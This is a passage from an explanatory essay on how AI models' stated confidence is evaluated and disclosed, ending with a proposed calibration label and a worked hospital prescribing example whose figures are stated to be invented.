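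This score rewards a model for declining when it would probably be wrong, so it gives some evidence of whether the model acts on its uncertainty. But a model could score 0.57 either by answering 57% of the questions, all correctly, or by answering every question and getting 78.5% right. Anthropic also publishes the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, which distinguish these cases. Even that breakdown doesn't show whether answers the model called 95% certain were right 95% of the time.

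OpenAI tested Astra on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes by earlier models. Astra's responses contained factual errors less often than GPT-5.6 Sol's and repeated the flagged mistake less often. OpenAI notes that these rates don't describe ordinary use. They also don't show how confident the wrong answers sounded.

Many of the figures also come from tests of the model without the safeguards or tools it usually has. Anthropic ran its factual test on Mythos 5.1 with no search tool, whereas most people use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards and often access to the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise reports agent tests without the safeguards applied in production. Testing the model alone makes sense for learning what the model itself does, but a hospital that buys the product also needs results for the whole product.

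Legal rules push companies towards disclosure, but confidence isn't their main focus. Anthropic says it complies with regimes including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that its framework for meeting them is for assessing and reducing systemic risks. A misleading 70% confidence figure beside a drug would hardly count as a systemic risk. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but a doctor can't tell from the accuracy of the answers how the confidence beside each one was produced.

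### What to state beside the number

*AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that "model facts" labels, which give clinicians calibration information in a short standard form, help them decide how far to trust a model. Such a label for the hospital's "B, 70%" could contain the following (the figures are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The model stated 95%. A Platt curve, fitted by the vendor, changed it to 70%. |
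| Fitting data | 2,000 answers to questions from adult wards, January to March, marked by pharmacists. The model had stated 95% for 400 of them, and 280 of those were right. |
| Date | Fitted on 2 April, last checked on 1 July |
| Model version | The exact version, system prompt and document store in use on 2 April |
| Does the model receive the number? | No |
| Refit when | The model, the prompt or the kind of patient changes |

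The last row follows the advice in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* for providers to name the changes that should trigger a new assessment.

The doctor's patient has failing kidneys. The 70% comes from 280 right answers out of 400, so it is fairly precise for the wards as a whole, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. But suppose the vendor tells the doctor that only 20 of the 400 answers were about kidney patients, and that 11 of those were right. That is 55%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The 70% may be right for her patient, but the log provides little evidence for it, so she has good reason to call the pharmacist.

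In September the vendor installs a new version of the model. The label still shows the April version, which prompts the hospital to check the old curve. Pharmacists mark 50 new answers for which the model stated 95%, and 43 are right. The new model's accuracy on such answers is probably between about 74% and 93%, so the old curve's figure of 70% is too pessimistic and the hospital needs a new curve.

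The row about access matters as soon as the doctor asks a second question. Because the model never receives the 70%, she has to include the doubt in that question if she wants it to affect the plan, for example by asking what the model would prescribe if B turned out to be unsuitable. If the label showed that the model receives the number, she could expect its plan to include alternatives even if she didn't ask for them, and she could reasonably complain if the plan relied entirely on B and offered no alternative.
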